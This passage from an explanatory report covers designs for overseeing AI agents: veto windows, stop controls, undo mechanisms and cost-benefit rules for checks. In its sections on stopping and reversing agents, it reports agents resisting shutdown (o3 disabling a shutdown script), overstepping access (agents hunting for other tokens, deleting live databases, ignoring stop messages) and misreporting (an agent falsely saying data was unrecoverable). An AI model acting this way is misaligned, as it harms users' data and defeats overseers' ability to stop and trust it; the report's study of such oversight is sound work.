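The event that starts the timer also matters. If the timer starts when the agent schedules the payment, a fault in the mail system can use up the whole hour. If it starts when the manager opens the message, the manager always gets an hour, but an unopened message blocks the payment indefinitely, as an approval gate would. Counting only working hours is a reasonable compromise, because the timer for a message sent late on Friday then can't run out before anyone returns.

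The message has to reach someone who can recognise a mistake and has authority to cancel, or a deputy when that person is away. If five managers get the same message, each may assume another has checked it, so one of them has to be responsible. The company could also notify the supplier, using the contact details already on file, since the supplier knows whether it has changed banks.

A workflow can also treat silence as refusal. If the payment request expired at 11:00 unless the manager approved it, the window would become an approval gate with a deadline. That suits a payment to a new account, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a payment to a fraudster. Treating silence as approval makes more sense when failing to act is worse, such as when an insurance policy lapses at midnight.

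A company that uses both defaults risks confusing its staff. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes US Air Force simulations in which people assigned tasks to several uncrewed aircraft and then re-routed them. Participants did both jobs faster when the two had a similar level of automation. When the levels differed, some acted on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. These simulations did not test veto timers, but a manager could be similarly mistaken about what happens if they don't respond. Each message should therefore state what will happen when the time runs out.

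### Consent and veto in experiments

Engineers call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared them in a study of people supervising up to four simulated aircraft. Management by consent gave the best performance, situation awareness and trust, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference, so the advantage may not be robust.

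Cummings and Mitchell also tested a veto window in an experiment. Twelve participants each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, with three participants at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before an aircraft armed or fired a weapon, and the aircraft proceeded unless the participant vetoed the action. At the other levels, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves and got varying amounts of help with the schedule.

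Messages in a chat window sometimes cancelled a target, and participants had to notice the message and prevent the attack. Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets in total, seven of them in the busier sessions. People with the veto window scored best on questions about the current situation, but they destroyed more cancelled targets than people at the two middle levels.

Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these participants were content to let the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with three people in each group could have detected only a very large effect. People with the least automation also destroyed more cancelled targets than the middle groups, so such errors can also occur without a veto window.

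The experiment also shows a risk of letting people ask for more time. Participants could request a later attack time when they were falling behind. Those whose software highlighted future busy periods and recommended schedule changes made the most requests in the busier sessions, and they performed worst. According to Cummings and Mitchell, the requests added to an already heavy workload. In the payment example, a busy manager could likewise keep pressing a button that adds ten minutes instead of checking the payments. One click that holds the payment until somebody decides would be better.

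Veto windows have also failed in combat. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. They did not veto the engagements that brought down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues see this as automation bias, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training. With so little time and such poor information, even a sceptical operator might not have stopped a launch.

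Requiring a person's consent can also fail. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

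The pilots were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do. The payment agent could cause a similar problem if paying the invoice also replaced the supplier's bank details for every future payment. A manager thinking only about the $40,000 might approve the payment, or let the timer run out, without considering the other change. The message therefore has to list every change the action will make.

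A recommendation can mislead people even when they make the choice themselves. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 students to choose which missile to redirect to a new target. A chart showed how much time was left to choose each missile. Students decided faster when the chart also ranked the best options. But with the ranking, they chose wrongly more often when they had intelligence that it did not account for and that made its top option wrong.

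After that result, Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would list the missiles that could reach the target without recommending one. The ranking had misled their students even though nothing happened until they circled an answer. Replacing a veto window with an approval gate would not have removed that bias, but a gate does block actions that nobody has looked at.

### How workload changes the length needed

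A window that is long enough for one action may be too short when many arrive. Suppose one reviewer checks an agent's announced actions in order, each check takes 30 seconds on average, and each action has a 60-second window. For the simplest kind of queue, the chance that the reviewer has not yet opened an item after time *t* is:

*P*(unread) = ρ × e^(−(μ − λ)*t*)

Here λ is the number of actions that arrive per minute, and μ = 2 is the number the reviewer can check per minute. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The constant e is about 2.718.

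If one action arrives per minute, the reviewer is busy half the time. The formula gives 0.5 × e^(−1), so about 18% of actions are still unread when the window closes. At 1.8 actions per minute, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 0.9 × e^(−0.2), or 74%, of actions are still unread. Backlogs take much longer to clear because the reviewer's spare capacity has fallen from one check per minute to one every five minutes.

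The reviewer must also finish the check before the window closes. Without ρ, the formula gives the probability that the check is still unfinished at that point.

| Actions per hour | Reviewer busy | Unread after 60 s | Unfinished after 60 s | Window needed to finish 99% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 18% | 37% | 4.6 minutes |
| 84 | 70% | 38% | 55% | 7.7 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 74% | 82% | 23 minutes |

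When the rate rises from 60 to 108 actions an hour, the work less than doubles, but the window has to be five times as long. A designer who sets the window during a quiet trial will therefore make it far too short for a busy day. The middle row shows a reviewer who is busy 70% of the time. Researchers who tested 42 US Navy personnel on redirecting simulated missiles proposed that level as the point beyond which performance declines markedly. Even at that level, for more than half of the actions, a 60-second window would close before the reviewer had finished checking.

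Designers can also reduce the unread share without lengthening the window. At 108 actions an hour, a second reviewer working from the same list would cut it from 74% to about 3%. Halving the average check to 15 seconds instead would cut it to 5%, but designers should time real checks before relying on this. In one simulation that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer on a routing task when automation was high because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid.

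The formula assumes that actions arrive independently at random, that most checks are short and a few are long, and that the reviewer always starts the next check immediately. But agents often produce actions in bursts. If ten arrive together, the tenth waits four and a half minutes on average, even if the reviewer was idle beforehand. The formula also assumes that the reviewer checks actions whose windows have already closed. Skipping those would help the reviewer reach later actions in time but leave the expired ones unchecked.

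Reviewers also fail to notice that something needs their attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a later paper by Cummings and Mitchell, used a simulation to estimate how many uncrewed aircraft one person could control. The estimate fell by up to 67% when it included the time aircraft spend waiting for the operator, mainly because the operator lost situation awareness. It still fell by 36% for a highly automated system that acted unless stopped. Real reviewers will probably fall behind sooner than the queue formula predicts, much as anaesthetists do when several operating theatres need them at once.

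Software can also slow the agent down by limiting how many announced actions can wait at once. With a limit of two, the agent must stop when the reviewer falls behind, so ten actions can't have their cancellation windows running at the same time. The work then proceeds at the reviewer's pace, which may remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

### Holds on suspicious payments

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have had a legal power to delay payments that they suspect a criminal has tricked someone into sending. Normally, the money must reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, an opinion from the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, it can now hold the payment for up to four business days.

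The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a summary on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. It must also need the extra time to make enquiries with the customer or another relevant party. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, adds that the suspicion needs an objective factual basis. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but does not by itself justify a hold.

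These rules settle most of the choices that the company with the payment agent faced. The hold is measured in business days and must last no longer than necessary. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what information would help the bank decide, unless it starts to suspect the customer too. HM Treasury (2024), which made the regulations, requires the bank to cover any interest and charges the delay causes, even if the payment never goes through. This gives banks a financial reason to hold few payments and decide quickly, although they don't have to compensate a customer for a missed investment.

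The FCA confirmed that banks may use the delay to try to talk the customer out of the payment, as well as to investigate it. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. If the bank is still suspicious after four days, its ordinary terms determine whether it can refuse the payment.

Some firms start payments on a customer's behalf, for example at an online checkout. The FCA decided not to make banks tell these firms about a hold, which leaves a gap. Respondents to its consultation warned that a merchant might think the sale had failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

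It is difficult to tell how much fraud the holds prevent. A fall in losses after October 2024 would be weak evidence that they work, because a requirement to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud took effect that month and gave banks another reason to stop it. Better evidence would be the share of held payments that customers withdrew after talking to their bank, compared with the share that turned out to be genuine.

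### Pauses in trading and software releases

Stock exchanges pause trading so that people can reconsider their orders. In the United States, before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it again. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. Separate rules pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Traders can cancel orders during a pause, and trading resumes without anyone having to approve it.

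The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. This is consistent with the halts calming the market, but no one can know what would have happened without them.

A halt can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in the market and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the scheme. The two thresholds were so close together that the first halt gave little protection against a closure. Traders may also have rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in. An announced delay can change the behaviour it is meant to control. The payment agent faces the same risk if a fraudster learns that payments go out unless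 somebody objects within an hour.

Software companies use staged release, which delays an update for most users while a few try it. Apple lets developers spread an automatic app update over seven days, starting with 1% of users, and pause it for up to 30 days in total. The update continues unless the developer stops it, so the rollout is a veto window in which early users' problems can warn the developer. Pausing protects people who have not yet received the update but doesn't remove it from those who have.

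On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its online Windows customers at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. If only 1% of those computers had received the update first, and staff had stopped it before the next stage, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for this type of update.

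That fault was unusually easy to catch because affected computers crashed almost immediately. A small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. If an update harms one user in 10,000 and the first stage has 1,000 users, the chance that it harms anyone in that stage is only about 10%. A fault that slowly corrupts records may not show up before the release reaches everyone, even if the first stage is large.

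### A one-second delay without an alert

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software was designed to delay emergency braking by one second.

Uber called the delay "action suppression". Its engineers worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When the software detected an emergency, it therefore delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator was supposed to take control during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

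| Time before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed its classification several times and did not predict a collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay, with no alert | Still looking down |
| 0.2 s | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road again |
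| 0.02 s | Handed over control as the operator steered | Turned the wheel |

The car was still travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, but drivers in takeover experiments needed just under three seconds on average to regain control. If the alert had sounded at the start of the delay, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds, which would probably still have been too little.

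Uber's software also delayed the wrong action. A veto window delays an action that might be harmful, so the situation stays the same while a person decides. Delaying a protective action is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, but the car kept moving toward the woman while the software delayed braking, which left less and less room to stop.

The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier movements and so could not predict her path. Even after the delay, it would not brake hard if braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. Uber later changed the software to keep the movement history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed in such cases.

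The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its impact. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking on the one who remained.

Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched these off while it was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it, without waiting for the driver to respond. The car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real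 system might have done worse.

A useful warning to the operator would have had to come even earlier. Uber's software had been tracking an object for more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency, and it kept changing its classification of the object. An alert about this uncertainty could have made the operator look up in time to brake, but it would also have sounded for many harmless objects.

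## Stopping an action under way and undoing it

After a veto window closes or a user approves an action, a supervisor who spots a mistake can still stop the action before it finishes or reverse what it has already done. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to refund 600 customers for a cancelled event. The agent starts and directs three other agents, called sub-agents, and gives each of them 200 names. Each sub-agent sends a refund every two seconds. After a minute, when the sub-agents have already paid 90 people, a manager notices that customers are getting $80 back for a $40 ticket.

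### What a stop control has to do

The manager must be able to reach the control from wherever they are. If the only stop button is on the computer that runs the agent, a manager who has only a phone can watch the refunds go out but can't stop them.

The stop must also take priority over the work in progress. Many agents read new messages only between steps, and the model may weigh "stop" against its other instructions. The stop control should therefore act on the software that runs the agent, which can block further commands whatever the model produces.

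Stopping the main agent may leave its sub-agents running, so the software needs to keep a list of every agent the task has started. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) mentions a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by roughly 700 OpenAI agents. A person who took ten seconds to stop each agent would need almost two hours to stop 700.

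Some work can continue after every agent has stopped. A payment company may still have refunds queued, or an agent may have scheduled a task for midnight. Claude Code's automatic reviewer has default rules against agents installing scheduled tasks or new login keys, both of which could outlast the session.

Revoking an agent's access protects against it when a stop command fails to reach it, provided the agent can't find another way in. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Cancelling one token would not have stopped that agent if it had found another.

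A stop command can also end the wrong task. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A stop control should identify each task by a unique number and show who owns it.

Products use the words "pause", "stop" and "shutdown" loosely, but a supervisor needs to know which of three things will happen:

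| Command | Step in progress | Queued actions | Access | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Continues to the next safe point | Wait | Unchanged | From the same point |
| Stop | Finishes or rolls back | Cancelled | Suspended | As a new task, after a person checks the results |
| Shutdown | Ends at once, perhaps half done | Cancelled | Revoked | After someone restarts the system and restores access |

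A pause is useful when a manager is unsure whether anything is wrong, because it does little harm if the agent was right. Shutdown is for an agent that does not respond to a stop command. Where stopping is dangerous, as in anaesthesia, the system also needs a safe fallback mode.

### Actions that are half complete

A database can handle an interruption by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the manager stops the agent in the middle of a transaction, the database discards every change in it.

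A refund is harder to stop safely because it involves two systems. The payment company sends the money, and then the agent marks the customer as refunded in the seller's database. If someone stops the agent between these steps, the customer has the money but the database doesn't show the refund. If the agent then restarts from the database, it will pay the customer again.

The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number and record it before sending the request. The payment company ignores any second request with the same number. After a stop, the software can look up the status of each refund by its number and sort the refunds into paid, unpaid and unknown. The manager then has a short list of unknown cases to check by hand.

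### A stop message that did not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. These instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's context, which is the text a model can process at one time. The software made room by summarising the earlier conversation, and Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost in the summary. The agent began deleting emails. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and ended the program.

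Nobody has confirmed Yue's explanation of the cause from published logs. If it is right, both of her safeguards depended on the model reading and following text in a chat. The approval requirement was lost when the software summarized the chat, and her stop messages had no priority over the deletions. If the email software itself had refused to delete anything without a click from Yue, that requirement would still have applied after the chat was summarized.

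### Requiring a model to accept a stop

Some developers also want to train models to accept being stopped. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Newer models have since replaced o3, but the experiment showed that a model working on a harmless task may disable its own stop control.

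Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to Reuters, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must consider any violation of the code a failure. An agent that ignored a stop and finished the refunds would therefore have failed, even if every customer got the right amount. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would then use the code to train its models.

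Training like this could make models more willing to stop, but it can't help if the stop command never reaches a sub-agent. It may not help in a case like Yue's either, if the model no longer has the instruction it is supposed to obey. A company that runs agents still needs a control that works without the model's cooperation.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A system can also be hard to stop because nobody has planned how to do it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

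Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. So if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and produced 4 million trades.

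Knight's staff had some warning. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

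That limit was $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in the first second, too quickly for anything but an automatic stop.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because Power Peg then ran on those servers too. They should have disconnected the router first, although reversing the most recent change is often sensible when software fails. A good stop procedure lets people disconnect a system before they know what is wrong with it.

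The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier failure. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data to produce live prices. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What interruption rates show

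Users interrupt AI agents, and experienced users do so more often. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code from a period when the software still asked for approval of each action by default. New users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

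Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy by experienced users, from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less favourable, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate almost doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

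The study did not measure how many harmful actions were under way or how many of them users stopped in time, so more frequent interruption does not prove that people step in before harm occurs. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns could still miss the only harmful one.

Many interruptions also had little to do with harm. An AI model sorted users' reasons for interrupting, and the most common (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study does not show how many.

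The rise has other possible explanations. Some interruptions may replace refusals, because users on automatic approval have to interrupt a mistaken action that they could have refused if they were approving each one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The study tracked accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

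A falling intervention rate is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions in an AI agent's work fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, or because they were watching less closely.

The time users have to interrupt an agent also varies widely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch an agent closely for that long.

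The agent can help by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that is confident but wrong, for example because it mistakes a live database for a test copy, has no reason to ask.

### Reversing what an agent has done

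Sometimes the damage is done before anyone can stop it. In April 2026, an AI coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a test system when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete stored data.

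The hosting company, Railway, kept the database and its backups in the same storage volume, so a single command deleted both. Crane's most recent separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

That change is a form of soft deletion, in which the system hides data and erases it only after a set period. The period has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the loss. Thirty days would be too short for a mistake that goes unnoticed for two months, as Claude's false police tip did. The agent must also not have permission to empty the trash. Soft deletion has a drawback when a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, because the data still exists.

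Versioning keeps the previous copy of a file each time the file changes. Claude Code's automatic mode relies on versioning when it allows unreviewed edits inside a project folder. But a version history covers only the files and changes the software tracks. For example, Claude Code's rewind feature restores files the agent changed with its editing tool but not those it changed with shell commands.

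Backups protect against larger losses if they are in a separate account that the agent cannot access. Restoring a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's work. Restoring a whole database also erases good changes that people made after the agent's mistake. If an agent changed 1,000 prices at 10:00 and an employee corrected 20 of them at 11:00, restoring the 9:00 copy would remove the corrections too. With a log of each change, people can reverse only the wrong ones.

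People should not rely on the agent to tell them whether they can undo its work. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database and told him it could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

A trial run can prevent some of these mistakes by showing what a command would change without changing anything. For a deletion, the software can count the matching records and show a sample. The data may change before the real run, so the software should cancel the deletion if the count is different by then.

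### Compensating actions and checking afterwards

Restoring an old copy does not work when an action has changed something in another organisation's systems. Garcia-Molina and Salem described an alternative in *Sagas* (1987), a paper on long database transactions. Each step *T* has a compensating action *C* that counteracts it. If a task fails after its third step, the system runs:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

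To arrange a trip, a system might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. The compensating actions cancel the car, then the hotel, then the flight. They do not necessarily restore the original situation, because the airline may charge a fee. A compensating action can also fail, so the system has to retry it or alert a person.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI agents in *GoEX* (2024). They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code before it runs. Their system therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to undo the result. It keeps earlier versions of files. It can leave a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or prepare a command that reverses the change. For online services, a language model writes a request that reverses the action, such as deleting a message the agent has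 just posted. Where undo may not work, the system limits what the agent can access.

*GoEX* presented a design and a prototype but did not test whether users would notice a harmful result soon enough to undo it. A language model that writes the reversing request can also make a mistake, so a designer should test each reversal on a copy of the data before relying on it.

Later systems developed parts of this idea. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives groups of planning agents compensating actions for each step. *STRATUS* (2025), a system for agents that repair cloud services, automatically undoes a repair that leaves the service worse than before. It doesn't have to wait for a person to notice the harm, but it works only for harm that the service's own measurements can detect. The 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes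 in a separate area until the user accepts them.

### Effects that cannot be reversed

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. The figure is rough because an AI model classified each action without seeing everything that happened afterwards. It also does not measure how serious the irreversible actions were.

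| Effect | What a person can still do | What they cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential file sent to a stranger | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of it |
| Password posted online | Change the password | Any use of it before the change |
| Payment to a fraudster | Ask the banks to recover the money | The loss, if the fraudster has withdrawn it |
| Drug overdose | Stop the drug and treat the patient | Any lasting injury |

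Financial transactions are often only partly reversible. After Knight's failure, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved. The firm had to close its remaining positions at a loss, so most of the $460 million was the cost of a compensating action. No payment can undo a disclosure or an injury, so protection against these has to come before the action, from an approval gate, a veto window or an operating limit.

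### Limiting how much one agent can change

Limiting how much an agent can do reduces the damage it can cause before someone stops it. That damage is roughly the number of actions per minute, times the loss per action, times the minutes until the stop takes effect. In the refund example, the three sub-agents together make 90 refunds a minute and overpay each customer by $40. If the manager needs two minutes to notice and stop them, the company overpays $7,200. With a limit of 10 refunds a minute, it would overpay $800, but the whole job would take an hour instead of about seven minutes.

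All the sub-agents have to share the limit, because three separate limits of 10 would allow 30 refunds a minute. The payment system should enforce it, so an agent with another token cannot avoid it. The company also needs a limit on the total, like the online shop's daily cap on discounts. A limit on deletions might require a person's approval before an agent removes more than 1% of a table, whether with one command or hundreds of small ones.

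Knight's failure shows why limiting each action is not enough. Its router capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the failure. Even if it had, it would not have limited the number of trades. The SEC pointed to a simpler check that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

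## Weighing the cost of delay against the harm prevented

A limit on refunds per minute reduces the damage from a mistake, but it makes customers wait longer for correct refunds. Approval gates, veto windows and hard stops also cause delays. Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the action, so a designer has to decide separately for each class of action, such as routine drug orders or payments to new accounts.

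### A rule for one class of action

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether a pharmacist should approve an AI system's drug orders before they take effect. The check pays if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D* + *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the average harm the check prevents per order. It multiplies the chance that an order is harmful (*p*), the catch rate (*c*) and the harm a harmful order does (*H*). The right side is the average cost of the check. *D* is the cost of delaying the order and *L* is the cost of the reviewer's time. The last term covers false stops, where *f* is the share of safe orders the reviewer blocks and *B* is the cost of blocking one.

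In this invented example, 2 in 1,000 orders are harmful, and each harmful order causes 100,000 in damage, in any currency. The pharmacist's time costs 2 per order. The pharmacist also blocks 2% of safe orders at a cost of 500 each, which adds about 10 per order.

| Type of order | Cost of delay | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Total cost | Net gain per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 | 60% | 120 | 17 | 103 |
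| Routine | 5 | 13.6% | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| Urgent | 200 | 60% | 120 | 212 | −92 |

The second row uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. For routine orders, even a reviewer that poor is worth having, because the check breaks even at a catch rate of about 8.5%. For urgent orders, even a perfect reviewer would prevent 200 of harm at a cost of 212, so better training or clearer prompts can't make the check worthwhile, though a shorter delay could.

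The pharmacist in this example makes far more mistakes than the AI. Out of 100,000 orders, the AI gets 200 wrong. The pharmacist misses 80 of those and blocks about 2,000 safe orders. The check is still worthwhile for routine orders because a harmful order is 200 times as bad as a false stop. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that passing cases from an AI to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the AI on those cases. Its decision rule therefore compares expected costs instead of counting mistakes.

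The value of a reviewer's time is easy to underestimate because a longer review delays everything else in the queue, which *Queue & AI* (2026) takes into account. If a busy pharmacist spends two minutes on a routine order, an urgent one may wait two minutes longer, so *L* rises with workload even if the pharmacist's pay does not. Green's forced pause may therefore have caused more delay than the 1.5 hours of physicians' time it took per error averted.

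### Adding checks can lower the catch rate

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers who check more orders may check each one less carefully. Suppose the pharmacist reviews 40 routine orders a day and catches 60% of the harmful ones, for a total gain of about 4,120. The hospital then has the pharmacist also review 160 safer orders a day, of which only 4 in 10,000 are harmful. At the same catch rate, each new check would gain 7, or about 1,120 a day.

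If the extra work halves the catch rate to 30% for all orders, the original checks gain only 1,720 and the new ones lose 800, so the daily gain falls from 4,120 to about 920. Adding the new checks is worthwhile only if the pharmacist still catches at least 52% of harmful orders. A designer should therefore start with the orders that benefit most from a check and recalculate the total each time they add another kind of order.

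*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions, while sending 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it is in real people.

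Turan also calculated the best policy without accounting for fatigue, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That policy sent almost everything to a person. A designer who ignores fatigue can therefore end up with too many checks.

Removing checks is also risky, because later actions may build on a mistake that nobody caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how errors spread this way. Under its model, about a fifth of actions should be reviewed when the expected harm of an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it. If errors didn't spread, none should be reviewed. The model is conceptual and not based on measurements, and its formula omits reviewers' mistakes and fatigue.

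### Act, delay, ask or forbid

The hospital could also forbid the AI system from placing an order at all, which makes sense if the order's harm and cost exceed its benefit. An unchecked order does 200 of harm on average. For a routine order, the check reduces this to 80 but costs 17, for a total of 97. If routine orders bring less than 97 of benefit on average, the hospital should leave them to doctors. For an urgent order, the total is 292 with the check and 200 without it, so the AI should place the order immediately if the benefit is more than 200, and not at all otherwise.

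Reviewing an order after it takes effect causes no delay, but it prevents only the harm that someone can still undo. Suppose the pharmacist reviews urgent orders an hour later, with the same catch rate and false stops, and can still reverse 90% of the harm. That review gains about 96 per order, while the same review beforehand loses 92.

Urgency and reversibility therefore settle most cases:

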